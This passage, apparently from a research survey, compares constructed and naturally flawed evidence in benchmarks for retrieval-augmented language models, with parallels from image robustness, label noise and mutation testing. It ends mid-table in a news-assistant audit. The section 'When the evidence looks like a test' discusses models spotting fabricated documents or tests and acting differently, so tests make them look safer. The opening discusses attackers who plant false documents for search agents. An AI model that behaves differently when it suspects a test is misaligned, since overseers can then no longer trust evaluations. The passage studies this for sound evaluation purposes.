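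An attacker can go further and write new text in response to each verdict, which the experiments described here did not test. DeepStress comes closest in one respect, because it writes a new document for every query, but its generator isn't given the agent's conclusions or directed toward any particular wrong answer. Its false documents fill every search result, which few real attackers could manage, but they also contradict each other in ways a competent attacker would avoid. The error rates it measures could therefore be higher or lower than those a real campaign would cause.

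## Artificial and natural evidence problems compared in text

Few of the experiments described so far also tested their systems on documents that were already flawed when the researchers found them. Two studies from 2024 compared constructed documents with real ones, and both concluded that the constructed ones had given a misleading picture of how models read. Their error rates are out of date because they tested small models that newer ones have long surpassed. The reasons for the differences are less dated, and some have little to do with whether the documents were artificial.

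### Fact-checked claims and web passages

Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built the DRUID dataset from 1,329 claims that fact-checkers had already judged. They searched for each claim on Google and Bing, split the pages into chunks, and used a ranking model to pick the most relevant chunks. They also included summaries from the fact-checkers' articles. Two annotators recorded whether each passage supported the claim, refuted it, or was insufficient to settle it.

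Of the 5,490 passages, 1,760 refuted the claim, 909 supported it, 2,730 were insufficient and 91 were irrelevant. About a third of the claims had at least one passage that supported them and another that refuted them.

Hagström and colleagues compared DRUID with two constructed datasets. CounterFact contains short false claims such as "Geoffrey Hinton is employed by BBC". One passage repeats the claim word for word, and another gives the true employer, Google. ConflictQA takes answers that Llama 2 7B gave from its parametric knowledge and pairs each with one supporting and one opposing passage, many of them written by a language model. In both datasets, every passage counts as sufficient evidence, so neither can be used to test how a model handles insufficient evidence, which affected half of DRUID. Hedging words such as "may" are also more common in DRUID, appearing in 37% of its passages,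 compared with 15% of ConflictQA's and almost none of CounterFact's.

DRUID does not represent ordinary searches. The researchers balanced the claims across sources and verdicts, 41% of the passages came from fact-checking sites, and half were published after the claim. A system checking a new rumour would not find such articles, so it would probably have insufficient evidence more often.

### How often the evidence contradicts the model

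In a context-memory conflict, the supplied evidence contradicts the model's parametric knowledge. Hagström and colleagues measured this by asking Llama 3.1 8B for a verdict without evidence and comparing that verdict with each passage. They report conflict rates of 97% for CounterFact, 71% for ConflictQA and 58% for DRUID, and conclude that such conflicts are less common in real evidence. But each figure covers only supporting or only refuting passages, whichever had more conflicts. The table uses the paper's counts to add the other kind and combine the two.

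| Passages that contradict Llama's own verdict | CounterFact | ConflictQA | DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting passages | 97% | 29% | 58% |
| Refuting passages | 3% | 71% | 7% |
| Both together | 50% | 50% | 24% |

The two combined figures of 50% follow from the design of the constructed datasets. Each claim comes with one passage supporting it and one opposing it, so one of the two must contradict whichever verdict the model gives. The conclusion still holds, since conflicts were about half as common in DRUID.

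DRUID's 24% conflict rate also depends on the model. Without evidence, Llama answered "false" for 80% of the supporting and refuting passages, and most of these passages were refuting. A model that always answered "true" would have conflicted with 66% of the same passages. A conflict rate therefore applies to a particular model and set of documents, and a tester has to measure it again when either changes.

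### How far a model follows a passage

To measure how much a passage changes a model's verdict, Hagström and colleagues introduced accumulated context usage, or ACU. They record the probability of each possible answer ("true", "false" or "none", meaning uncertain) before and after the model sees the passage. They then divide each change by the largest change that was possible in that direction:

- if the probability rose: (after − before) / (1 − before)
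- if it fell: (after − before) / before

A change counts as positive if it agrees with the passage and negative if it doesn't, and ACU adds up the three. (The paper's formula also divides by three, but its published values are sums, which run from −3 to 3.)

One real claim in DRUID is that coloured blocks on toothpaste tubes show whether the ingredients are safe. After Llama was shown a passage refuting the claim, its probability for "false" rose from 0.64 to 0.76, a third of the possible rise. "None" stayed at 0.21, and "true" fell from 0.14 to 0.02, 86% of the possible fall. The ACU is the sum of these fractions, about 0.33 + 0 + 0.86 = 1.19. Both "true" and "false" changed by 0.12, but the change in "true" adds more than twice as much to the ACU because "true" could fall by only 0.14, while "false" could rise by 0.36.

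| Llama's average ACU | CounterFact | ConflictQA | DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting passages | 1.10 | 1.65 | 0.39 |
| Refuting passages | 0.40 | −0.22 | 1.28 |
| All passages | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| All passages, prompt without examples | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.34 |

According to the paper's summary, constructed datasets inflate a model's use of evidence. For Llama, this holds for supporting passages but not for refuting ones. The overall result depends on the prompt. Llama used DRUID's evidence more than any other dataset's with the main prompt, which contained three worked examples, but less than any other's with the simpler prompt. The researchers had tuned the main prompt on a sample of DRUID, which may have favoured that dataset.

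Hagström and colleagues call a negative score "context-repulsion", because the model moves away from what the passage supports. The published counts suggest something milder. After reading ConflictQA's refuting passages, Llama answered "none" in 52% of cases, and ACU counts any rise in "none" as a move in the wrong direction. Uncertainty was sometimes reasonable. One passage labelled as refuting the claim that Canada's women's field hockey team plays field hockey says that the team "plays football as well", which doesn't refute the claim. ConflictQA's labels come from how its authors produced the passages, and a human reader checking them would have caught this error.

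A simpler comparison is how often Llama dropped a verdict that a passage contradicted. The counts give minimum figures:

- CounterFact, supporting passages: 100%
- ConflictQA, refuting passages: 50%
- DRUID: 77% for supporting passages and 76% for refuting ones

Llama's results on the real passages fall between its results on the two constructed datasets. A tester using CounterFact would have expected Llama to follow the evidence every time, and one using the refuting half of ConflictQA would have expected it to resist the evidence far more often than it did on real passages. Artificial documents vary so much that two constructed datasets can differ more from each other than either does from real text.

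The other model in the study, Pythia 6.9B, had a lower average ACU than Llama on all three datasets with both prompts. This supports using constructed evidence to rank models, but comparing only two models of unequal ability is a weak test. The ranking also does not hold for supporting passages alone, where Llama is well ahead on CounterFact but Pythia is ahead on DRUID.

Some of the smaller findings on artificial text also held for natural text. Whether a passage cited an outside source made little difference to Llama in either ConflictQA or DRUID. This agrees with earlier work on constructed text. In ConflictQA, Llama relied more on supporting passages that shared many words with the claim, but this relationship was weak in DRUID.

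### Real documents that correct a mistake

Most experiments on context-memory conflict start with a question the model can answer and supply a document with a false answer. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) instead uses questions the model got wrong and supplies a real document with the right answer.

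The researchers selected the cases in three stages. First, the model answered questions from six collections without documents. The researchers then discarded the correct answers and any that the document did not contradict, such as those that were merely too broad. Finally, the model answered the remaining questions again with the document provided. For example, when asked which disease Nikola Tesla caught in 1873, the model first answered malaria, while the document gave cholera.

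Llama2-7B kept its wrong answer in only 0.4% to 3.4% of cases, depending on the collection. Kortukov and colleagues contrast this with *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), in which Longpre and colleagues swapped names in documents to contradict the model. According to Kortukov and colleagues, models in that study kept their original answers in up to 20% of cases on the Natural Questions collection and up to 75% on NewsQA. Llama2-7B's figures for the same collections were 1.4% and 0.8%. They conclude that models ignoring what they retrieve is not a significant practical problem.

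The studies behind this contrast differ in at least three ways. They used models from different generations, and Kortukov and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which GPT-3 models kept their answers less often than Longpre's models had under the same name-swapping method. They also used different kinds of documents, which is the difference Kortukov and colleagues set out to examine. Finally, Longpre's documents contradicted correct answers, while the real ones contradicted mistakes, and a model is probably less certain of its mistakes.

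Certainty alone could explain a large difference in how often a model keeps its answers. Suppose a model keeps 5% of its uncertain answers and 40% of its confident ones, whatever kind of document contradicts them. If 90% of its mistakes are uncertain, it keeps 8.5% of its mistakes. If 20% of its correct answers are uncertain, it keeps 33% of its correct answers. The second rate is almost four times the first, although artificial text has no effect in this example. To isolate the effect of artificial text, a researcher could have a language model write documents that correct the same mistakes as the real documents, then compare the two kinds on the same questions.

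A model can also give up a wrong answer without finding the right one. Llama2-7B switched to another wrong answer in 9.3% to 36.3% of cases and was correct in 77% on average, even though every document contained the answer. Some of these switches may be the original wrong answer reworded, because the researchers counted an answer as kept only if it matched the original exactly. They also assumed perfect retrieval, so the study leaves out insufficient passages, which make up half of DRUID.

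### A failure that swapped names conceal

In the few cases where Llama2-7B kept its wrong answer, the document was more likely to mention that answer. For example, when asked for the main performer at a Super Bowl half-time show, the model kept its original answer, Beyoncé, although the document said that Coldplay headlined, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests. Across the six collections, the model's wrong answer appeared in 32% to 88% of the documents that did not change its answer, compared with 5% to 28% of all the documents in the test. Kortukov and colleagues call this effect parametric bias.

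Swapping names replaces the model's answer with another name, so the original answer usually disappears from the document. Real pages, however, mention related people and places, and a model's wrong answer may well be one of them.

The researchers found the pattern in real documents, then tested it with artificial edits. They added the model's wrong answer after the document, under the words "Unrelated text". On SQuAD, a collection based on Wikipedia articles, this raised the share of wrong answers that Llama2-7B kept from 0.4% to 12.0% and lowered correct answers from 90.3% to 77.3%. A further check would be to add a wrong name that the model had not given. If that did as much harm, the cause would be general distraction rather than parametric knowledge.

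Removing the wrong answer from documents that contained it helped much less. The share of mistakes that Llama2-7B kept fell by 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points, but its share of correct answers barely changed, falling slightly on most collections. With the wrong answer removed, the model mostly made a different mistake. Kortukov and colleagues suspect that some of these failures come from limited reading ability, which a bias towards remembered answers would not explain.

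### The disagreements that searches return

Experiments with planted documents mostly study disagreements between a correct source and a false one. For *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (2025), Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues collected Google search results for 458 questions, about nine per question, and had experts classify how the sources disagreed. They also defined a suitable response to each kind of disagreement and measured how often models gave it. The last column shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on, the best of the models they tested under an ordinary prompt.

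| How the sources relate | Questions | Suitable response | Gemini responds suitably |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Answer directly | 78% |
| Different but compatible answers | 115 | Combine them | 83% |
| Conflicting opinions or research findings | 115 | Describe the disagreement neutrally | 36% |
| Outdated information | 62 | Use the latest figure | 74% (with the row below) |
| Misinformation | 5 | Ignore the false source | |

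Only five of the 297 questions whose sources differed involved misinformation. For a question about when the fifth season of *Prison Break* came out, one page gave the date of the final episode, an ordinary slip far milder than the severe errors that DeepStress prompts its generator to produce. Cattan and colleagues chose questions likely to provoke conflict, so the counts don't show how common each kind of disagreement is in everyday searches. But they suggest that a benchmark made only of false documents misses most of the ways real sources differ.

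It may also reward the wrong habit. When experts disagreed, Gemini often presented one side or leaned heavily towards it. In a test with one true and one false document, choosing a side is exactly what earns the mark. When the researchers told Gemini which kind of conflict it faced, its score on disputed questions rose from 36% to 88%, so it could describe a disagreement fairly once it knew there was one. (Gemini 2.5 Flash also graded the responses, including its own. A check on 100 examples found that the grader agreed with people 89% of the time.)

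Some disagreements exist only because the evidence is cut short. For the question "When did Toyota first come?", Google's snippets give 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles show that the dates refer to different events, such as the founding of different divisions and the first sales of cars. The conflict is partly a product of the system's design, since a system that reads whole pages would not face it.

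A test that uses real documents can still be artificial. For *SealQA*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote questions specifically to make search engines return conflicting or unhelpful pages. They limited the hardest set to 111 questions that five models failed in every one of 10 to 15 attempts. GPT-4.1, one of the five, scores 0% on this set because of this selection, so its score doesn't estimate how often it fails on real searches. GPT-5, which they tested later, reached 43.2%, although they warn that it may have had access to the published questions.

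On a broader set of 254 questions, search results helped some models and harmed others:

| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 37.8% | 63.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (high effort) | 10.6% | 16.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4% | 11.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 lost half its accuracy when given real search results, so such results can make a model less accurate. The researchers pasted Google results into the prompts of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, while the other two GPT models used ChatGPT's own search. Pasting can't fully explain the drop, since GPT-OSS improved with pasted results, but DeepSeek-R1 might have done better if it had been able to search again.

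### Patients whose signs disagree

Discordant evidence occurs naturally in hospital records. In *CARE*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) searched the records of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital for hours in which a patient reported no pain and was neither agitated nor deeply sedated, yet had dangerously low blood pressure for more than five minutes. Models tested on the resulting dataset, MIMIC-DOS, must predict whether the patient's organ function will get clearly worse within 12 hours.

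A patient can be comfortable and have low blood pressure, so the two signals can both be accurate, whereas a swapped name contradicts the true one. The difficulty is deciding which signal matters more for the prediction. Deleting or falsifying an entry in the record would not reproduce that difficulty.

Several of the systems that Liu and colleagues tested, built on recent open models, strongly favoured one answer regardless of the patient. The researchers' own method, which gathers evidence in stages, gave more balanced predictions. MIMIC-DOS contains only discordant cases, so the study can't show how much harm the discordance did. Comparing these patients with others whose signs agreed would help, but the two groups would differ in other ways too, and experimenters can't make the same patient's signs agree.

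Even this natural dataset has an artificial balance of outcomes. Of the 25,090 eligible patient-hours, 2,179 (8.7%) preceded a deterioration, but the test contains 500 that did and 500 that did not. Liu and colleagues balanced the test to make comparisons clearer and note that this balance does not reflect deployment. A system that correctly identifies 70% of each group would be right in 70% of its alarms on the test, but in only about 18% on the original pool, where the much larger number of stable patient-hours would produce more false alarms.

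### When the evidence looks like a test

A model may behave differently because it can tell that a document is fabricated, or that the whole task is a test. Constructed text can look unusual. Hagström and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher the more improbable a model finds a text. For Llama, the average was 173 for CounterFact's template sentences, 16 for DRUID's web text and 8 for ConflictQA's passages. The template sentences were therefore much less predictable than the web text, while ConflictQA's passages were more predictable. A model could use such differences to identify a fabrication, but these figures don't show whether it does.

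If a model recognises fabricated documents and ignores them, a test that uses them can make it look safer than it is. Suppose it recognises 60% of a researcher's planted documents, ignores all of those, and accepts half of the rest. Its error rate is 20%. If it recognises only 10% of a skilled forger's documents and still accepts half of the rest, its error rate is 45%. Comparing clean and damaged versions of the same case does not remove this problem, because only the damaged version contains the clue that a document is fabricated.

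Recognising a test could also make a model look worse than it is. A model that treats a task as a reading exercise may repeat a false document's claims because it assumes the examiner wants to know what the document says. This may partly explain why models rarely commented on the bowling-ball treatments in MedCounterFact.

Comparing documents that a model recognises as fabricated with those it doesn't would give a poor estimate of the effect of recognition, since the recognised documents are probably cruder in other ways. A better experiment would keep the falsehood fixed and vary the clue that reveals it, for instance by putting the same wrong date in a template sentence and in an otherwise genuine web page. The researcher should ask whether the model can spot the fabrication in a separate run, because the question invites suspicion. The same approach works for studying the effect of recognising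 a test. The researcher could present one file as an exam question and again as part of an ordinary day's work, and see whether the model's decision changes.

### What constructed documents do better

With real documents, researchers have to work out what the evidence supports, and people disagree about it. DRUID's annotators reached an agreement of 0.71, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and only 0.50 for claims from one fact-checking site. An experimenter who changes a name knows what changed, but one who asks a generator for a refutation still has to check that it wrote one, as the hockey passage shows.

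Real documents also differ in many ways at once. Llama was more likely to follow refuting passages from fact-checking sites, which Hagström and colleagues suggest is because these pages are more assertive and address the claim more directly. Their data can't separate these two explanations, but an experimenter could do so by rewriting the same passage in a more tentative style without changing its argument.

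For rare problems, artificial examples may be the only practical option. Cattan and colleagues' dataset has only five misinformation questions, so even if a model handled all of them correctly, its true error rate on such questions could still be as high as 45%. Finding more natural examples is slow. Pham and colleagues needed six researchers and eight months for their 254 questions, spending more than an hour on each, while a program can plant thousands of falsehoods in an afternoon.

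Some designs use real text but control the mix of helpful and unhelpful pages. In one version of *SealQA*, Pham and colleagues hide one helpful web page among 12, 20 or 30 other real pages that look relevant but don't help. They can add distractors without changing the question or the page that answers it. They used a language model to remove distractors that might reveal the answer, so the design depends on the accuracy of that filtering.

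## The same comparison in images, training labels and software

Researchers in computer vision and software testing have compared artificial with natural damage on a much larger scale than text researchers have. They usually score many systems on both kinds of damage and calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means the scores fall on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

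### Separating robustness from general ability

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced a measure that corrects for the tendency of strong models to do well on every test. They took 78 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without any special training for robustness. They plotted each model's accuracy on the standard test against its accuracy on a harder one and fitted a line, using a scale that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The line gives β(*x*), the accuracy on the harder test that one would expect from an ordinary model with standard accuracy *x*. Effective robustness is how far a model exceeds that expectation:

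effective robustness = accuracy on the harder test − β(accuracy on the standard test)

The scores for models A and B below are an example from the paper. Model C and the expected values are invented.

| Model | Standard test | Harder test | Drop | Expected on harder test | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 5 | 70% | +5 |
| B | 90% | 76% | 14 | 82% | −6 |
| C | 90% | 82% | 8 | 82% | 0 |

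B scores higher than A on the harder test only because it started 10 points ahead. C loses fewer points than an ordinary model that starts at 80%, but it does no better than its own standard score predicts. To test a proxy, a researcher calculates effective robustness separately for artificial and natural damage, then correlates the two. If a correlation remains, the artificial test provides information that the standard score does not.

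Effective robustness is a poor guide to which model to buy, since B still makes slightly fewer errors than A on the harder test. Taori and colleagues report a more extreme case on a test that takes a model's worst result from a set of neighbouring video frames. Models trained to resist adversarial attacks (tiny changes to pixels, meant to cause errors) averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness. But among models that share a common design, ResNet-50, those with this training were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the same test than the ordinary version.

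### Street scenes in bad weather

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared how artificial and natural image damage affect models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. All the models were trained on Cityscapes, a set of photographs taken in ordinary weather. The natural damage came from ACDC, which contains similar scenes photographed at night and in fog, rain and snow. The researchers created the artificial damage by applying 15 operators to Cityscapes images at the third of five severity levels. They scored each model by how well the regions it marked overlapped with the true ones.

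| Artificial damage | Real condition | Correlation | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 operators | All ACDC conditions | 0.759 | 58% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 75% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 46% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 12% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 7% |

The first row supports using the average to choose between models whose scores are far apart, but not to predict how many errors a model will make in real bad weather. If three models scored 70, 60 and 50 on artificial damage and 40, 35 and 30 on real damage, the correlation would be 1, but the artificial scores would be 20 to 30 points too high.

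An individual operator can be a poor stand-in for the condition it is named after, even when the average across operators is good. Artificial fog predicted performance in real fog poorly. Artificial frost, which overlays a picture of frost on the image, did better. Artificial snow predicted well even though it doesn't look like real snow. Visual resemblance was therefore an unreliable guide to which operators would work as proxies.

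These correlations are imprecise. The paper lists 26 combinations of model design and components for Cityscapes. Even if these 26 models were independent, the fog correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0 to 0.65, and the snow correlation from 0.72 to 0.94. The models are related to one another, so the real uncertainty is larger. Snow is probably a better proxy than fog, but frost's advantage over fog could be partly chance.

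General model quality could explain the entire 0.759 correlation. The models range from U-Net, introduced in 2015, to designs from 2023, and the newer ones are probably better in any weather. If accuracy on clean images had a correlation of 0.87 with both the artificial-damage scores and the ACDC scores, that alone would produce a correlation of 0.87 × 0.87 = 0.76 between them. However, the weak results for fog and brightness show that general quality does not raise every correlation. Agnihotri and colleagues did not control for clean accuracy. A simple way to check whether the artificial damage adds anything would be to test whether scores on damaged images predict ACDC scores better than clean Cityscapes scores do.

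The researchers conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy for bad weather, so there is no need to photograph it. Their results for fog and night contradict this, at least for anyone who needs to know how a car will cope in those conditions.

### Why other studies found weaker links

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions and found much weaker relationships. One of their natural tests was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by the same procedure as the original ImageNet test. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 correlated at only 0.24 with robustness to artificial corruptions and at −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. No single artificial measure consistently predicted performance across the natural tests.

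Robustness to blur or altered brightness predicted robustness on newly collected photographs, like those in ImageNetV2, relatively well. But training models on blurred or brightened images did little to make them more robust on those photographs. So a measure that predicts which models will do well may not show developers how to improve them.

The low correlations with ImageNetV2 are weaker evidence against artificial tests than they look, for two reasons. First, ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs, so the comparison tests whether robustness to blur and noise predicts robustness to new photographs. Agnihotri and colleagues tested an easier prediction, from artificial bad weather to real bad weather. Second, standard accuracy predicted the ordinary models' ImageNetV2 scores almost perfectly. Even the models that stood out at the top scored only 1 to 2 points above that prediction, and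 chance variation can hide a real relationship when differences are that small.

The choice of operators also matters. In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) measured whether training a model on one of 40 operators made it more robust to another. They used the results to sort the operators into six categories, including blurs, spatial changes and colour distortions. They then assembled thousands of small benchmarks at random and checked how well each predicted the accuracy that 21 models lost on five natural test sets.

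With six operators per benchmark, the average correlation was 0.668 when the operators came from two categories, 0.694 from three and 0.716 from all six. Taking three operators from every category raised it to 0.748. ImageNet-C, the established set of 15 corruptions, reached 0.702. Over-representing some categories made prediction worse. For benchmarks of 12 operators, the correlation fell from 0.740 when the categories were evenly balanced to 0.680 when they were most uneven.

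No selection was best for every target. ImageNet-P, an established benchmark of subtle changes, had the highest correlation with ImageNetV2 (0.920) and the lowest with a collection of artistic renditions (0.437). The broad selections that Laugros and colleagues recommend had lower correlations with ImageNetV2 than both established benchmarks.

Laugros and colleagues report a correlation of 0.857 with ImageNetV2 for corruptions much like those used by Taori and colleagues, whose earlier study found 0.24. The two teams tested different models and measured different things. Laugros and colleagues used the plain drop in accuracy, which tends to be smaller for more accurate models. They state that their models had comparable accuracy on undamaged images, but the models range from the small ResNet-18 to a much larger network trained on far more images. The 0.857 alone therefore doesn't show how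 much of the correlation reflects robustness.

### Results from newer models

More recent comparisons are smaller and also disagree. *GRAPE-Bench* (2026) tests models that answer questions about driving videos. MiniCPM-V 4.5 beat Cosmos-Reason2 under all four kinds of artificial damage, but Cosmos-Reason2 won under each of the four matching real conditions. Both models have about 8 billion parameters, so they are more closely matched than an old model and a new one. Still, the reversal may come from case mismatch rather than from how the damage looks, because the artificial versions keep the original videos and questions, while the real footage shows other scenes and has its own questions.

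*Towards Robust Semantic Correspondence* (2025), by contrast, found that the same training method came first on artificially and naturally damaged images. It compared ways of training models to match the same point on two objects, such as the left wing mirror in photographs of two cars. The winning method led only narrowly on the natural images, scoring 64.54 against 64.34 for the runner-up and 62.75 for the baseline. Those images had no clean versions, so the researchers could measure each method's score but not how much the damage had reduced its accuracy.

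Some researchers now adjust artificial damage to match real examples. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, measured how rain and snow change the appearance of real photographs and required each severity level of its artificial weather to fall within the middle 80% of the real range. This works as a manipulation check, but the paper states that it does not show whether rankings would carry over to real weather.

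Most of these tests apply one kind of damage at a time, but a wet night combines darkness, glare and raindrops on the lens. *SenseBench* (Zhong, An and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 models on identifying faults in satellite images and found that the models did far worse when several faults overlapped. For some faults, such as cloud cover, the researchers judged artificial versions inadequate and used real images.

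### Wrong labels, invented and found

Artificial damage can also mislead developers about which remedies work. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, using wrong labels in training data. Wrong labels cause a model to learn false generalizations, whereas damaged evidence misleads a trained model about a single case, so effect sizes may not transfer. But the experiment controls the amount of natural label errors unusually well.

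Researchers usually simulate labelling errors by giving random wrong labels to a chosen proportion of training images. To get real errors, Jiang and colleagues searched the web for pictures of each category and had three to five people check each of 212,588 images. They then replaced correctly labelled pictures with ones the search had returned under the wrong name. This let them set the share of wrong labels at the same ten levels, from 0% to 80%, for both kinds of error.

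The table shows accuracy averaged over the ten levels for models trained from scratch on two image collections. MentorMix is the researchers' own method for handling wrong labels.

| Training method | Everyday objects: random errors | Everyday objects: web errors | Car models: random errors | Car models: web errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.3% | 64.9% | 53.8% | 77.7% |
| Dropout | 59.3% | 65.7% | 62.8% | 84.1% |
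| MentorNet | 61.8% | 65.1% | 56.8% | 78.9% |
| Mixup | 60.7% | 66.0% | 64.2% | 82.5% |
| MentorMix | 70.9% | 67.0% | 67.7% | 83.6% |

Web errors did less harm than random errors under ordinary training, especially for cars. One likely reason is that a web search for a particular car tends to return something related, such as a similar car, while a random label may have nothing to do with the image. For everyday objects, the gap mostly disappeared when the researchers started from a model already trained on ImageNet (82.3% accuracy with random errors and 81.6% with web errors).

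Web errors were also harder to correct. On everyday objects, MentorMix improved on ordinary training by 12.6 points when the errors were random but by only 2.1 when they came from the web. MentorNet beat Mixup on these objects with random errors but lost to it with web errors, so the ranking of methods depended on the type of error. On cars with web errors, Dropout, a much older technique, did slightly better than MentorMix, despite the paper's claim that MentorMix, its own method, consistently outperformed the others.

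The theory that models learn general patterns before they memorise wrong labels also held less well for the natural errors from the web. With random errors, accuracy falls as models memorise the wrong labels, so developers can limit the harm by stopping training early. With web errors, this fall was much smaller and almost vanished for cars, so there was little to gain from stopping early.

*NoisywikiHow* (2023) reports similar results for text. Natural labelling errors did less harm than the same proportion of random ones, and many remedies that worked on random errors failed on natural ones. Similarly, in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026), models trained only on artificial fog did slightly worse in real fog than a model trained only on clear weather. A developer who trains a model on artificially deleted passages therefore has good reason to test it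 on naturally incomplete files before claiming an improvement.

### Planted software faults

Software testers have long planted faults to judge their tests. A program makes many copies of the software, each with one small change, such as a plus sign turned into a minus. These copies are called mutants, and a test set's mutation score is the share of mutants it detects. Testers use this score as a proxy for how well the tests would find real mistakes.

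Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, compared mutants, which are deliberately planted faults, with 357 real faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For each real fault, they took the developers' tests with and without a test that exposed it, and counted how many of about 230,000 mutants each version detected. If the added test also detected at least one new mutant, the mutants had represented the real fault in a way useful to testers, because trying to raise the mutation score (the share of mutants detected) could have led them to write that test.

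This happened for 262 of the 357 faults (73%). The researchers examined the other 95 by hand. For 25 of them, a stronger version of an existing operator would have produced a suitable mutant, and for seven, a new operator would have. They could think of no suitable operator for the remaining 63:

| Kind of real fault that no operator could imitate | Faults |
|---|---|
| The algorithm was wrong, and developers had to change or rewrite it | 37 |
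| The program contained code that should not have been there | 7 |
| The code called a similar but wrong function, such as one for a percentage instead of a cumulative percentage | 5 |
| The mistake depended on code elsewhere in the program | 4 |
| Arithmetic went wrong at extreme values | 4 |
| The code broke an assumption made by another component | 3 |
| Only one particular wrong value would reveal the problem | 3 |

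Most of the missed faults involved a mistaken idea about what the program should do. An operator that makes small local changes can generate many faults that resemble careless slips without generating any of this kind.

The amount of code that a set of tests runs has much the same role here as general ability has for image models, because tests that run more code detect more faults of every kind. Added tests that ran new code caught additional mutants in 94% of cases, compared with 59% for those that did not. Just and colleagues therefore made a second comparison using automatically generated tests, counting only mutants in code that both sets of tests ran. For 182 of 194 real faults, the tests that found the fault still had significantly higher mutation scores than those that missed it. Mutants thus passed a check that artificial image corruptions largely failed on ImageNetV2.

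The real faults were a selected group as well. The researchers began with 1,179 candidate repairs and discarded those whose fault they could not reproduce with a test or whose fix they could not separate from other changes. The 73% figure therefore applies only to mistakes that someone noticed, fixed and could trigger again. Mistakes that nobody noticed may resemble mutants less.

### Which lessons apply to documents

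The correction for general ability applies directly to text if it also includes the no-documents baseline. A researcher could predict accuracy on naturally flawed documents from scores on intact documents and scores with no documents, then check whether adding scores on artificially damaged documents improves the prediction. This would require dozens of systems, and the DRUID study had two.

The method of Laugros and colleagues could help researchers choose operators for text. Deleting random sentences and deleting random paragraphs may be nearly the same test, so a benchmark that includes both would give the same weakness double weight. Training a model on one and testing it on the other would show how much they overlap. The manual review by Just and colleagues is also easy to copy. Researchers could read a few hundred real failures and check whether any existing operator could have produced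 each one. Operators that delete sentences or swap names probably could not produce a contract amendment that overrides an earlier clause without citing it.

A search agent's task resembles another vision task, estimating a moving camera's position from its images. *Failure or Drift?* (2026) notes that one bad image can distort all later position estimates. The researchers therefore did not expect artificial and real damage to produce errors of the same size, and instead compared how methods failed and how they ranked under each. The effect of a small difference between artificial and natural documents may likewise grow with each step a search agent takes.

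The biggest obstacle to borrowing from vision research is that damage to a document often changes the correct answer, as it did with the Acme claim. Snow in a street image, whether real or artificial, doesn't change the correct answer, because a pedestrian in a blizzard is still a pedestrian.

As a result, the scoring rule can create or destroy a correlation. Suppose that when evidence is missing, system A keeps its original answer in 90% of cases and system B in 40%, and that both abstain in the rest. Each system's rates are the same for artificial and natural gaps. If a researcher marks the original answer as correct for artificial gaps, A scores 90% and B scores 40%. If annotators decide that the natural gaps call for abstention, A scores 10% and B scores 60%. The artificial test would seem to rank the systems backwards, even though it reproduced their behaviour perfectly.

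Mutants are closer to damaged documents in this respect, because a small edit to a program also changes its meaning. But the correct output can be found by running the repaired program, while someone has to read an edited document to decide what the correct output should be. Matching artificial damage to measurements of real damage, as in CrowdCC, is also less useful for text. An experimenter can match the length of documents or the number of missing pages, but removing the word "not" from a sentence reverses its meaning and barely affects any such measurement.

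## What deployed systems show

An auditor testing a deployed system doesn't have to simulate evidence problems, because the system finds its own documents, which may be incomplete, outdated or false. But the auditor usually sees only the question, the answer and a few links, and has to work out afterwards whether problems with the evidence caused any errors in the answer.

### An audit of news answers

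In May and June 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked four AI assistants about the news and graded the replies. The results are in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). (The EBU, or European Broadcasting Union, is an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC led the study with it.)

The 30 core questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each broadcaster put them to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and asked the assistants to use that broadcaster's articles where possible. The journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They looked for problems with accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and opinions the assistant had added. An accuracy problem was "significant" if it could materially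 mislead a reader.

Of all the answers, 45% had at least one significant problem of some kind. Sourcing problems affected 31% and accuracy problems 20%.

The 31% mainly measures whether the cited pages support the answer, so it is not a rate of bad evidence. An answer with no links may still be based on sound documents. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers, which accounts for much of its high rate in the table below.

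The accuracy ratings come closer to showing whether an error came from poor evidence or from misuse of good evidence. When journalists found a significant error, they also recorded whether the assistant had misreported their own organisation's content while citing it as a source. The table gives those counts, excluding errors in direct quotations.

| | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity | All |
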